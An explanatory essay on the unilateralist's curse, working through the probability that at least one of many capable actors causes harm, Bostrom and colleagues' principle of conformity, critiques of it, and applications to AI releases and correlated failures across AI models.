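# The unilateralist's curse and the risk from many capable actors

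## How one act among many becomes likely

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group of well-meaning actors, each able to act alone, to take a harmful step too often, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their opening cases, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by emitting sulfate aerosols. Nineteen consider the idea and decline. The twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost one degree.

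If many actors can each cause a disaster, a small risk from each can add up to a large risk overall. The unilateralist's curse rests on this arithmetic, which people now apply well beyond cases of honest disagreement, often in arguments about AI. An "actor" here is a person, group, company, state or AI system that decides or acts as one unit, and a capable actor is one that could cause the harm without anyone else's consent.

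### From one actor to N

The formula is easiest to derive from the chance that nobody acts. Suppose each of the twenty nations has a 5% chance of releasing the aerosols (the number is invented). Each nation then holds back with probability 0.95. If the nations' choices are independent, two nations both hold back with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and all twenty hold back with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. So there is about a 64% chance that at least one nation releases the aerosols, even though each nation is unlikely to do so.

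In general, let N be the number of capable actors and p the risk per actor, meaning the probability that one of them causes the harm in a stated period. Each refrains with probability 1 − p, all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, and the probability that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

When p is small, 1 − p is very nearly e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, so the probability that at least one of the N actors acts is close to 1 − e^(−Np). When Np is also small, this probability is close to Np, the expected number of actors who act. Np overstates the probability because it counts a case twice when two actors both act, and it can exceed 1 for the same reason.

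The chance of at least one act reaches one half when e^(−Np) = 1/2, or Np ≈ 0.693. The number of actors needed is therefore about 0.693/p, which is about 693 if each carries a risk of one in a thousand and 693,000 if each carries a risk of one in a million.

| N | Np | At-least-one probability | Added by one more actor (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.090 |
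| 1,000 | 1 | 63.2% | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 0.0000045 |

The last column shows how much one more actor adds to the probability that someone acts, which is p(1 − p)^N. A newcomer changes the outcome only if all N existing actors refrain, which has probability (1 − p)^N, and the newcomer then acts, which has probability p. The increase is nearly p when ten actors are already present and almost zero when there are ten thousand.

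This flattening matters for policy, though people who use the formula as a warning don't always mention it. Someone who thinks five actors are capable has good reason to care about a sixth, but if the number is already ten thousand, at this p, there is almost no reason to care about one more. Even halving the ten thousand would leave the probability of at least one act at 99.3%. Reducing it below one half would require cutting N below 693, or p to about a fourteenth of its value. Since the result depends almost entirely on the product Np, a tenfold cut in either has about the same effect.

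A well-known statement of the AI version, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), relies on the Np approximation. The paper cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. It argues that the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills millions is proportional to the number of such people, so if AI assistants give the skills to orders of magnitude more people, the risk rises by orders of magnitude too.

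The total risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of people only while it is small. If each of the 30,000 people carried a risk of one in 30 million a year, the total would start at 0.1% a year. Ten times as many people would raise it to 1%, and a hundred times as many to 9.5%. A thousand times as many would raise it to only 63%, so growth would no longer be close to proportional. But if each person carried a risk of one in 30,000, the total would already be 63% a year before any AI assistant arrived, and it could not grow by orders of magnitude. The formula does not determine which starting point is closer to the truth, so that has to be judged from the historical record.

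### Unequal actors and many years

Real actors differ. If actor 1 carries risk p_1, actor 2 carries p_2, and so on, the chance that nobody acts is the product of the separate chances of refraining, and the at-least-one probability is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)...(1 − p_N).

If members act independently and each one's risk of acting is small, the probability that at least one acts is close to 1 − e^(−S), where S is the sum of the individual risks. A few members can account for most of S.

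Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put forward a worry with this shape. In an essay that Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* quotes, he describes a "disturbed loner" who wants to kill but lacks the skill, and whom AI would raise to the capability of a PhD virologist, a person unlikely to share the motive. Take some invented numbers. Let 30,000 experts each carry a risk of one in a billion, and let 100 newcomers each carry one in a thousand. The experts' risks sum to 0.00003 and the newcomers' to 0.1. The newcomers make up a third of one per cent of the capable actors and account for nearly all of the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues' proportionality takes for granted that the people whom AI makes capable resemble those who were capable before. Amodei's fear is that they won't, in which case a headcount would understate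 the change. (It could also overstate it, if the newcomers were mostly students and hobbyists with no wish to hurt anyone.)

More years raise the risk in the same way as more actors. If each actor's yearly risk p stays the same, N actors over y years amount to Ny actor-years, and the probability of at least one act is 1 − (1 − p)^(Ny). A hundred actors, each with a yearly risk of one in a thousand, produce a 9.5% chance in one year and 63.2% in ten, the same as a thousand actors in a single year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei reasons similarly. He would bet against biological attacks following immediately once they become widely possible, but he considers the risk "added up across millions of people and a few years". With one million people and three years, a yearly risk per person of roughly one in 4.3 million is enough for an even chance of at least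 one attack. Nobody can measure a rate that low by watching individuals, so the argument is hard to confirm or refute.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence, argues that people might prevent catastrophic misuse for some time and then see it happen anyway, because the AI systems, the institutions or the relevant actors have changed. This supports counting the risk over several years, but if systems and institutions change, p also changes from year to year, and the calculation needs a separate factor for each year instead of a simple exponent. The paper adds that several independent sources of catastrophe raise the total probability. The unequal-risks formula covers this case too, with hazards in place of actors.

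### Two situations with one formula

The letter p can stand for quite different things, and much confusion follows from treating them as one.

In the curse as Bostrom and colleagues defined it, the actors all want the common good but disagree about whether the step would do more good than harm, and p is the chance that an actor honestly judges the step to be beneficial when it is actually harmful. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia. Many others could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In a less clear case, perhaps four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb by the late 1970s, and each had kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced it together and published it because they believed that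 nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake.

In the other situation, some actors are malicious or at least careless. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what would happen would then destroy many cities. He calls the extreme part of this group the "apocalyptic residual", meaning actors who would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, which restates the argument for general readers, says that for any imprudent, immoral or self-defeating action, some fraction of humans will always choose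 it. Here p is that fraction. It describes the people who hold the means, and they need not have misjudged the common good.

Many arguments about AI involve both situations in sequence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a research team that releases an AI system with biological research skills to speed up research and save lives. Other teams might think the release too dangerous, but the least risk-averse team decides, which is the unilateralist's curse. Somebody then repurposes the system to develop a bioweapon. This is the second situation, with a different N and a different p. One well-meaning team's mistake has set the new N by giving users access to the system. Suppose that ten teams each have a 5% chance of releasing the system, and that after a release a thousand users each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the harm. The probability of a release is 40%, and the probability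 of harm after a release is 63%, so the overall probability of harm is about 25%.

The distinction matters most for remedies. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, a norm that actors in such a group should act alone less readily than their own judgement suggests. They address it to anyone "acting out of concern for the common good", and this restriction is essential. A well-meaning actor who learns that nearly everybody else thinks a step harmful has a reason to hold back, but an actor who wants the harm would take the same information as confirmation that the step would work. The norm also can't apply to the lab employee who lets a secret slip, because the employee never decided to reveal it.

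In another example with invented numbers, a thousand well-meaning actors each carry a risk of 0.1%, and five malicious actors each carry a risk of 20%. The probability that at least one of them acts is 88%. If the principle of conformity worked perfectly and brought the first group's risk to zero, the probability would still be 67%, even though the norm would have changed the behaviour of 99.5% of the actors.

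Some remedies for the curse could make the second problem worse. Sharing information is the natural way to resolve honest disagreement, but it can also spread dangerous knowledge. In Bostrom's story of easy nuclear weapons, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the trick and wants his colleagues to stop publishing. He will fail to persuade them unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the knowledge further. Bostrom therefore looks to measures that don't depend on a malicious actor's goodwill, chiefly preventive policing and global governance, along with more limited steps such as background checks in some laboratories and DNA synthesis through a small number of closely monitored providers.

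Still, conformity among well-meaning actors can reduce malicious harm where they control access. In the earlier example, a norm that kept all ten research teams from releasing would also have kept the thousand users from gaining the capability. It would not have stopped people who already had the means or could get them elsewhere.

### What the formula assumes

Four assumptions hold the calculation up, and the sums above used all of them without argument.

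One assumption is that the actors are independent, meaning that what one does gives no information about what another will do. Without independence, multiplying the actors' separate chances of refraining need not give the chance that they all refrain. Twenty nations that rely on the same climate model could all make the same mistake and act, or all hold back. Np is still an upper limit on the probability that at least one acts, however the actors depend on each other, but the true probability may be far lower.

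The formula also holds p fixed while N changes. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, objects to this for the first situation. It accepts the formal result of Bostrom and colleagues but points out that the result depends on actors failing to adjust for their position, a condition that informal accounts often omit. A careful actor who knows that many others could take the same step, and that none has, will require stronger evidence before taking it, so p falls as N grows. This objection doesn't obviously apply to someone who wants the harm, though fear of punishment or the presence of rivals might also shift that person's p in either direction.

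Using a headcount for N also assumes a fixed threshold of capability, where each actor either can cause the whole harm alone or cannot cause it at all. The figure of 30,000 people able to make new pathogens rests on this assumption. A person whom an AI system helps through half of the steps does not clearly fit either category.

Finally, this calculation assumes that the first act does all the damage and later acts add none. That assumption fits the aerosols reasonably well, but it is a poor fit for a weapon that destroys one city. Bostrom notes the trade-off between destructiveness and ease: a more destructive act can endanger civilization even if it is harder to carry out. If a catastrophe took three separate acts, its probability at Np = 1 would be about 8%, compared with 63% when one act is enough. Where each act does its own damage, the expected harm keeps growing in proportion to Np,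 so the ten-thousandth actor adds as much as the first.

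## When well-meaning actors misjudge the same decision

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N takes the risk per actor, p, as given. For actors who all want the common good, Bostrom and colleagues derive p from how harmful the step is and how far people tend to misjudge it.

### The model step by step

Each of N actors is considering an initiative, such as spraying the aerosols. Its true value to the common good is V*, which is negative if the initiative would do more harm than good. In the model, V* is the same whoever goes ahead. Nobody can observe V* directly, so each actor forms an estimate equal to V* plus an error d. The errors are independent draws from one distribution. An actor goes ahead if its own estimate is positive.

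Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. When V* is negative, an actor wrongly goes ahead if its error is large enough to push the estimate above zero, which means d > −V*. So

p = 1 − F(−V*),

and the probability that at least one of the N actors goes ahead is 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues use normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so values are measured in units of a typical error. If the step's true value, V*, is −1, each actor has a 15.9% chance of judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one actor takes the step is 49.9% with four actors and 57.8% with five. (The paper states that the chance passes 50% at four actors, but it is slightly below that.) The risk is this high even though each actor judges correctly 84% of the time and errs towards caution as often as towards optimism.

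| True value V* | One actor goes ahead | At least one of five | At least one of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 57.8% | 96.8% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 10.9% | 36.9% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The expected loss is the harm multiplied by the chance that it happens. For five actors, it is greatest near V* = −1, at about 0.58, compared with 0.42 at −0.5 and 0.22 at −2. Slightly bad ideas do little harm, and actors rarely mistake terrible ones for good ones. However, the harm at V* = −1 can still be large, because −1 means one typical error below zero. If nobody knows how to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe, typical errors are huge, and even the catastrophe may have a V* of only −1.

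*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, includes a short proof that the chance of a wrongful act rises towards 1 as N grows. The one exception is when errors have a maximum size and V* is further below zero than that maximum. No actor then makes a big enough mistake to act, so adding actors doesn't raise the chance of a wrongful act.

Errors of judgment rarely stop a good initiative. At V* = +1, the group misses the step only if all five actors wrongly reject it, which happens about once in 10,000 times. A group of unbiased individuals is therefore strongly biased towards action. If the individuals lean towards pessimism, the two biases can partly cancel, though the 2013 paper suggests that this may be rare.

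### Auctions, juries and vetoes

The idea comes from auction theory. Suppose several firms bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them. Their estimates may be right on average, but the firm with the highest estimate wins and probably pays too much. This is the winner's curse, and it gets worse with more bidders for the same reason that V* = −1 gets more dangerous with more actors. But an overoptimistic bidder loses its own money and may learn from the loss, while most of the harm from a mistaken aerosol programme falls on everybody else.

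The unilateralist's curse is consistent with Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. A majority vote depends on the middle of the group's opinions, where errors cancel, while unilateral action depends on the highest estimate, which rises further above the truth, on average, with each new member. The five actors facing V* = −1 make the wrong choice 3.1% of the time if they vote, but at least one of them makes it 57.8% of the time if they act separately.

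If the rule is reversed so that any one actor can block the initiative, the most pessimistic actor decides, and the group acts too rarely. Among five actors, a good step with V* = +1 fails 57.8% of the time, and a bad one almost never gets through. Bostrom and colleagues' mythical example is the god Baldr, whom the underworld would have released if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. National interest explains many vetoes, but some may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by saying the resolution would impede peace talks.

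Treaties have this weakness both when they form and afterwards. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a paper on nested agreements, points out that forming an agreement always requires every party's signature, whereas almost any party can usually leave alone, as under the Paris climate agreement. A pact not to do something dangerous therefore depends on every member judging the pact worthwhile at the start and continuing to think so.

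### Three ways to conform

Under the principle of conformity, each actor should reduce their likelihood of acting alone, or of blocking an action alone, to the level that would remove the group's bias if everyone complied. That level is usually above zero, so the principle does not ban either one. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to reach that level.

One response is shared deliberation, in which the actors pool their data and arguments and hope to agree. Often they can't do this, because they don't know who the others are or because explaining the danger may spread it, as in the story of Szilard. Even full discussion can leave people disagreeing. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational actors cannot disagree if they start from the same prior beliefs and have common knowledge of one another's conclusions and rationality, but real people seldom start from the same priors.

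Actors who can't talk to each other can still correct their own estimates. An actor's choice changes the outcome only when all the others hold back, so it should value the step as if its own estimate were the most favourable in the group, just as a careful bidder values an oil field as if its bid had won. It should then act only when its estimate exceeds a threshold above zero. The best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four, in units of the error's standard deviation. With four actors and V* = −1, a threshold of 1 reduces the chance of a wrongful act from 49.9% to 8.8%. But it also blocks a good step with V* = +1 6.3% of the time, up from almost never.

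These thresholds rest on the assumption that the true values of initiatives are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so that harmful proposals are as common as good ones. They also depend on errors being independent, and on each actor knowing how many others there are and that all of them use the same threshold. The assumed spread of true values matters little, since the threshold for two actors stays between about 0.51 and 0.56 however wide the spread. The assumed average matters more, because the right threshold is higher if most proposals of a given kind are harmful. Real actors usually don't know how many others there are, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do the calculation even if they did.

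The last route is to "comply in action, defy in thought", which means deferring in action while keeping one's own opinion. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person able to take the step decide on it, removes the group's bias towards action, because the tallest person isn't selected for optimism. But the group then errs as often as one person would, so it gets no benefit from its numbers. A majority vote does much better. The percentages below come from the same model with five actors.

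| Rule | Harmful step (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good step (V* = +1) fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Each acts only above the best threshold (about 1.13) | 8% | 5% |
| The tallest decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| All act on the average of their estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Any one can block | 0.01% | 57.8% |

The low error rates for voting and averaging depend on independent errors, and they rise if the actors share a mistake.

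Restricting a vote to people able to take the step would bias it towards enthusiasts, since some people lack the capability only because they thought the project was a bad idea. Including everyone the step would affect seems fairer, but outsiders can't vote on whether to publish a secret without learning it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that insiders could instead imagine how informed outsiders would vote. They also suggest deferring to existing laws and customs where these prevent unilateral action, or creating a new procedure where none exists. American microbiologists created one in 1974, when they stopped recombinant DNA research until the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. National law helps less with a global risk, because the most permissive country can then act as the unilateralist.

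### Rational actors without a rule

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* challenges the need for any such norm. Suppose three scientists are separately deciding whether to publish a risky paper. Publication is as likely to be good as bad, and each scientist has a private impression that is right 75% of the time. If all three follow their impressions, one who favours publishing can reason that her choice matters only if the other two stay silent, which would mean that both think publishing is bad. With two impressions against publishing and one for it, the chance that publishing is good is 25%, so she should stay silent too. Following one's own impression is therefore not an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no actor gains by changing only their own.

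Permanent silence doesn't work either. If everyone stays silent whatever they think, their silence carries no information, and a scientist should go back to trusting her own impression. The remaining option is to randomise. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* calculates that with fifteen such scientists, each one who favours publishing should do so about 15% of the time.

If all fifteen scientists naively follow their impressions, they publish a harmful paper 98.7% of the time. Randomising lowers that to about 43%, and they also suppress a good paper about 18% of the time. As the number of scientists grows, these figures settle near 42% and 19%, so a harmful publication does not become certain. But a majority vote of the fifteen would be wrong only 1.7% of the time. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen scientist decide, such as the tallest, would have an average error rate of 25%, against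 about 30% for randomising. Armstrong (2012) had already suggested, in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, that giving identical actors different roles could plausibly do better than the best strategy they can all share. He also proved that this best shared strategy is an equilibrium, so among actors with the same goals and no means of communicating, nobody who understands it has a reason to deviate from it.

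This objection refutes the loose claim that more altruists always means more disasters. It is weaker against the principle of conformity, because correcting for one's own optimism is one way to follow that principle. Whether people make this correction unprompted is still disputed. The essay cites research that found impressively rational bidding by firms in federal auctions. But *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces results from a 1994 laboratory experiment in which bids averaged 3.78, while fully rational bidders would have offered about 3.

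### Dissenters who were right

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Many other people had clearance to read the documents, and presumably most of them thought a leak would be wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet. The 2013 paper gives Galileo as another awkward case for the principle, which seems to imply that he should have listened to the Church. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, adds Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It argues that loyalty, punishment and conformity already hold people back, and that a general norm of deference would slow progress further. It accepts the need for caution with weapons technology, but holds that the dangers there are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are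 a minor factor.

Bostrom and colleagues offer several answers, some stronger than others. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the ones who did damage, which is plausible but hard to check. The group whose views count may also include people who couldn't act themselves. For example, many Americans outside the government might have voted for Ellsberg's leak. This gives the right verdict on the leak, but it makes the principle easy to stretch, because a would-be leaker can nearly always imagine an electorate that agrees with him.

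The 2016 paper argues that the curse can be real even if unilateral action has done more good than harm so far. Perhaps past societies were much too deferential, and the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of dissent. Or perhaps humanity was lucky, and the many separate gambles on science amounted to a single bet that happened to turn out well. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle of conformity now, but if the curse was offsetting excessive deference that still persists, adopting the principle could make things worse. The paper suggests, without trying to measure it, that science since the Enlightenment may have come to reward originality, which would leave less deference for the curse to offset.

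Two readers of the essay raised points that seem to me​an more for dangerous technology than the list of heroes does.

One point was that Ellsberg's case fails the model's first condition, since many of the people who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers exposed and can't be assumed to have had the common good in mind. The other was that earlier inventors mostly affected when a technology arrived, whereas some new technologies could wipe out humanity. We can learn little about mistakes of that kind from the ones humanity has survived.

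Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters. Institutions often manage the curse even when nobody involved has heard of it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. Entrepreneurs should try ideas that most people think worthless, because the market weeds out the failures at tolerable cost. Armstrong thinks no city will start its own geoengineering programme over the world's objections, because international negotiation would get in the way. He expects the curse to matter most for rare but extreme risks, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he says future AI fits all three descriptions. Extreme risks are particularly hard to estimate because so little data exists. Experts rely instead on models that give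 different results, so their estimates spread out. In the 2016 model, this means that the errors get larger while V* stays the same, and p rises.

### What well-meaning AI developers can do

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the curse to advanced AI, since developers who try to act responsibly will still disagree about what is safe. The curse applies most closely to decisions such as publishing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because a single developer can release it and nobody can recall the copies. A conscientious developer considering such a release should ask who else could have released something similar and why they didn't. Their restraint is evidence of danger only if danger was the reason for it, so a company that keeps its model private to protect its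 revenue provides no evidence about V*.

Deliberation and voting need governance tools that AI developers say are missing. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The signatories agree on little else. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked reaction. The model describes this kind of disagreement among informed people with broadly similar aims, and the disagreement is a reason to settle on a procedure before the contested decision arrives.

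The model fits the decision to build a dangerous system less well than the decision to release one. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of a step doesn't depend on who takes it, but many developers believe it does. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticises a plan by the writer Scott Alexander under which the more careful companies would build powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin reduces the reasoning to "we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate". If one company really is safer and its rivals will go ahead regardless, its choice to race may be right, and the 2016 model can't show otherwise. But a company's belief that it is safer is also an estimate subject to error. Any company can believe this about itself, and the one that overrates itself most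 will feel most entitled to race. The case for discounting one's own optimism applies to this belief as much as to estimates of V*.

The principle gives no reason against a developer pausing its own training, because the developer is neither acting for the whole group nor blocking the group from acting. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version in which a company stops capability research, moves its staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if others don't follow. He concedes that promising this in advance poses a difficulty, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies tend not to do.

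All of this relies on willing participants. Commercial motives already make actors less willing, and Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, considers that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even though rival companies are asking for one. Partial compliance also achieves less than the number of compliant actors suggests. If four of five actors adopt the best threshold and the fifth keeps following its own estimate, the chance of a wrongful act at V* = −1 is about 21%, compared with 8% under full compliance, and most of that 21% comes from the fifth actor. That actor means well and might be persuaded to comply. But the principle corrects only honest mistakes, so it doesn't address another case that Rendall and colleagues consider, in which an actor proceeds with malevolent intent and gains a decisive advantage.

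## When actors share causes of failure

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N can be badly wrong when actors are not independent. Suppose a thousand actors each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the harm. If they are independent, the probability that at least one of them causes it is 63.2%. Now suppose instead that all of them will act if a hidden fact is true, and none will otherwise. If that fact has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true, each actor's risk is unchanged, but the probability that at least one causes the harm is only 0.1%. If instead a lottery picks exactly one of them to act, each actor's risk is still one in a thousand, but the harm is certain.

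So even with accurate estimates of each actor's risk, the overall risk could be anywhere between 0.1% and 100%. Narrowing that range requires knowing how the actors' failures are related.

### A risk per actor that nobody knows

If p is uncertain and the same for every actor, the first act is evidence that p is high, and therefore that the other actors are more dangerous than they seemed. People who use the formula usually leave this out, because they insert a best guess for p and treat it as known.

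The correct calculation averages the chance that everyone refrains over all the values p might have. Write E[...] for an average of this kind. On a graph, (1 − p)^N is a curve that bends upwards, and for any such curve the average height is at least the height at the average point. This is Jensen's inequality. It gives E[(1 − p)^N] ≥ (1 − E[p])^N, and therefore

1 − E[(1 − p)^N] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])^N.

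Using the average p can overstate the chance of at least one act but can't understate it. A rise in p above the average increases that chance by less than an equal fall reduces it, because much of the extra risk falls in cases where somebody else would have acted anyway.

The size of the gap depends on how uncertain p is. Each row below has a thousand actors and an average p of 0.001.

| What is known about p | At least one act | At least two | At least five | Average number of acts, if there are any |
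|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.001 | 63.2% | 26.4% | 0.4% | 1.6 |
| It follows a Beta(1, 999) distribution | 50.0% | 25.0% | 3.1% | 2.0 |
| It is 0.01 with probability one tenth, otherwise zero | 10.0% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 10.0 |

Under the Beta(1, 999) distribution, smaller values of p are more likely than larger ones. Its density is 999(1 − p)^998, so the average of (1 − p)^N is 999/(N + 999), which is very close to one half for a thousand actors. In the last row, there is a 90% chance that p is 0 and a 10% chance that it is 0.01. If p is 0.01, a thousand actors are almost certain to include one who acts.

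The expected number of acts is Np, which equals 1 in every row. If the chance of at least one act falls while the expected number stays the same, the acts must come in clusters. Uncertainty about p is therefore reassuring only where the first act does all the damage. If each act destroys one city, the expected loss is the same in all three rows, but losing five or more cities is over twenty times as likely in the last row as in the first.

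The number of actors also matters less when p is uncertain. With ten thousand actors, the probability of at least one failure is over 99.99% if p is known and 90.9% under the Beta distribution, but it is still 10.0% in the last case.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) applied this reasoning to why humanity sees no sign of other civilizations. In their simplified example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a star, and each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor takes its average value of 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion, and the probability that none of 100 billion stars produces a civilization is 3.7 × 10^−44. If the factors vary over their whole ranges instead, that probability rises to 21.45%. The average chance per star is the same in both calculations, but in the second, a low value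 for one factor, such as the chance that life starts at all, would apply to every star at once.

The example is extreme because the uncertainty covers many orders of magnitude, but uncertainty about p for engineered pandemics or AI agents could also be very wide. People who use Jensen's inequality as reassurance can be misled, because it applies to the average p and they often insert the value they find most likely instead. In the last row of the table, the most likely value is zero, which would give a risk of zero when the right answer is 10%.

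### Known differences between actors

When actors are independent and their risks are known, differences between their risks raise the probability that at least one fails, provided the average risk stays the same. Suppose that 100 of the thousand actors each carry a risk of 0.01 and the other 900 carry none. The average is still 0.001, but the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%, slightly more than the 63.2% for identical actors. If only ten actors carry any risk, at 0.1 each, the probability is 65.1%, and if only two do, at 0.5 each, it is 75%.

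This happens because, for a given average, the product of the actors' chances of refraining is largest when those chances are equal. Concentrating the risk in fewer actors leaves fewer cases where several act, since each actor counts only once. The expected number of acts is still 1, so having fewer of these cases means a higher chance of at least one act.

This case is easy to confuse with the last row of the table because both involve one tenth and 0.01. If a known tenth of the actors each carry a risk of 0.01, the overall risk is 63.4%. If there is a one-tenth chance that all of them do, it is 10.0%. If each actor has an independent one-tenth chance of being dangerous, it is 63.2%. The formula remains exact when we don't know which actors are dangerous, but it can be badly wrong when we don't know how dangerous the whole population is.

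Amodei's worry about the "disturbed loner" involves both differences between individuals and uncertainty about a whole group. Loners are more dangerous than virologists, and allowing for this difference slightly raises the probability of at least one attack if the average probability per person stays the same. We are also uncertain how often loners with the means would attack. Because this uncertainty applies to all of them, allowing for it could greatly lower the probability of at least one attack.

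### One flaw in many copies

A common cause is a single fact, flaw or event that makes many actors fail or refrain together. AI systems are especially prone to this because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model. Suppose there are ten models with a hundred copies each, every copy has a 0.001 chance of failing, and all the copies of a model fail together or not at all. There are then only ten independent chances of failure, so the chance of at least one failure is 1.0%, rather than the 63.2% obtained by treating every copy as an independent actor (N = 1,000). Any failure, however, involves a hundred copies at once.

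This comparison holds each copy's risk fixed, which may understate the risk of a common model. An attacker who finds a weakness in one copy can reuse it on all the others, so attackers have more reason to search for weaknesses when everyone runs the same model. A common model could therefore raise p while it lowers the number of independent chances of failure.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten AI agents running the same model forecast the answers to 50 questions. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means no connection and 1 means identical errors. Ten forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. The ten agents as a group were right 67.6% of the time, and a single agent working alone was right 70.2% of the time, so the other nine did not detectably improve accuracy.

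Inserting 1.4 for N in the formula would be a mistake, because that number measures how much averaging improves a forecast. The chance of one rare failure depends on how often extreme cases coincide, which an overall correlation doesn't determine. Actors' aims also affect how their errors correlate, and a thousand users of one model share its flaws but not a motive. When the experimenters told some agents to bet against the truth, those agents' errors had a correlation of −0.33 with the honest agents' errors.

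Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. If that pattern continues, the most capable systems will also have the most similar failures.

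The same paper includes a simulated job market that tests the formula almost directly. Each of twenty firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If firms ranked people at random, an applicant would miss every interview with probability (1 − 0.25)^20, or 0.3%. When each firm ranked real résumés with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Twenty firms gave applicants roughly as many chances as five or six independent firms would have. (Some of the firms will have picked the same model, and some résumés presumably deserved rejection everywhere.)

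That last qualification applies to the whole literature. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that two unconnected models will agree more than their accuracy predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. The amount of dependence a researcher finds therefore varies with the baseline. For example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods and designs as causes. But it measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have errors with a correlation of 1. The shared outcomes could account for much of the reported correlations.

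The source of the dependence does not always matter for the at-least-one formula, though. If every system fails on the same hard problem, counting the systems as separate chances is wrong, whether they fail because of their common training or because of the problem itself.

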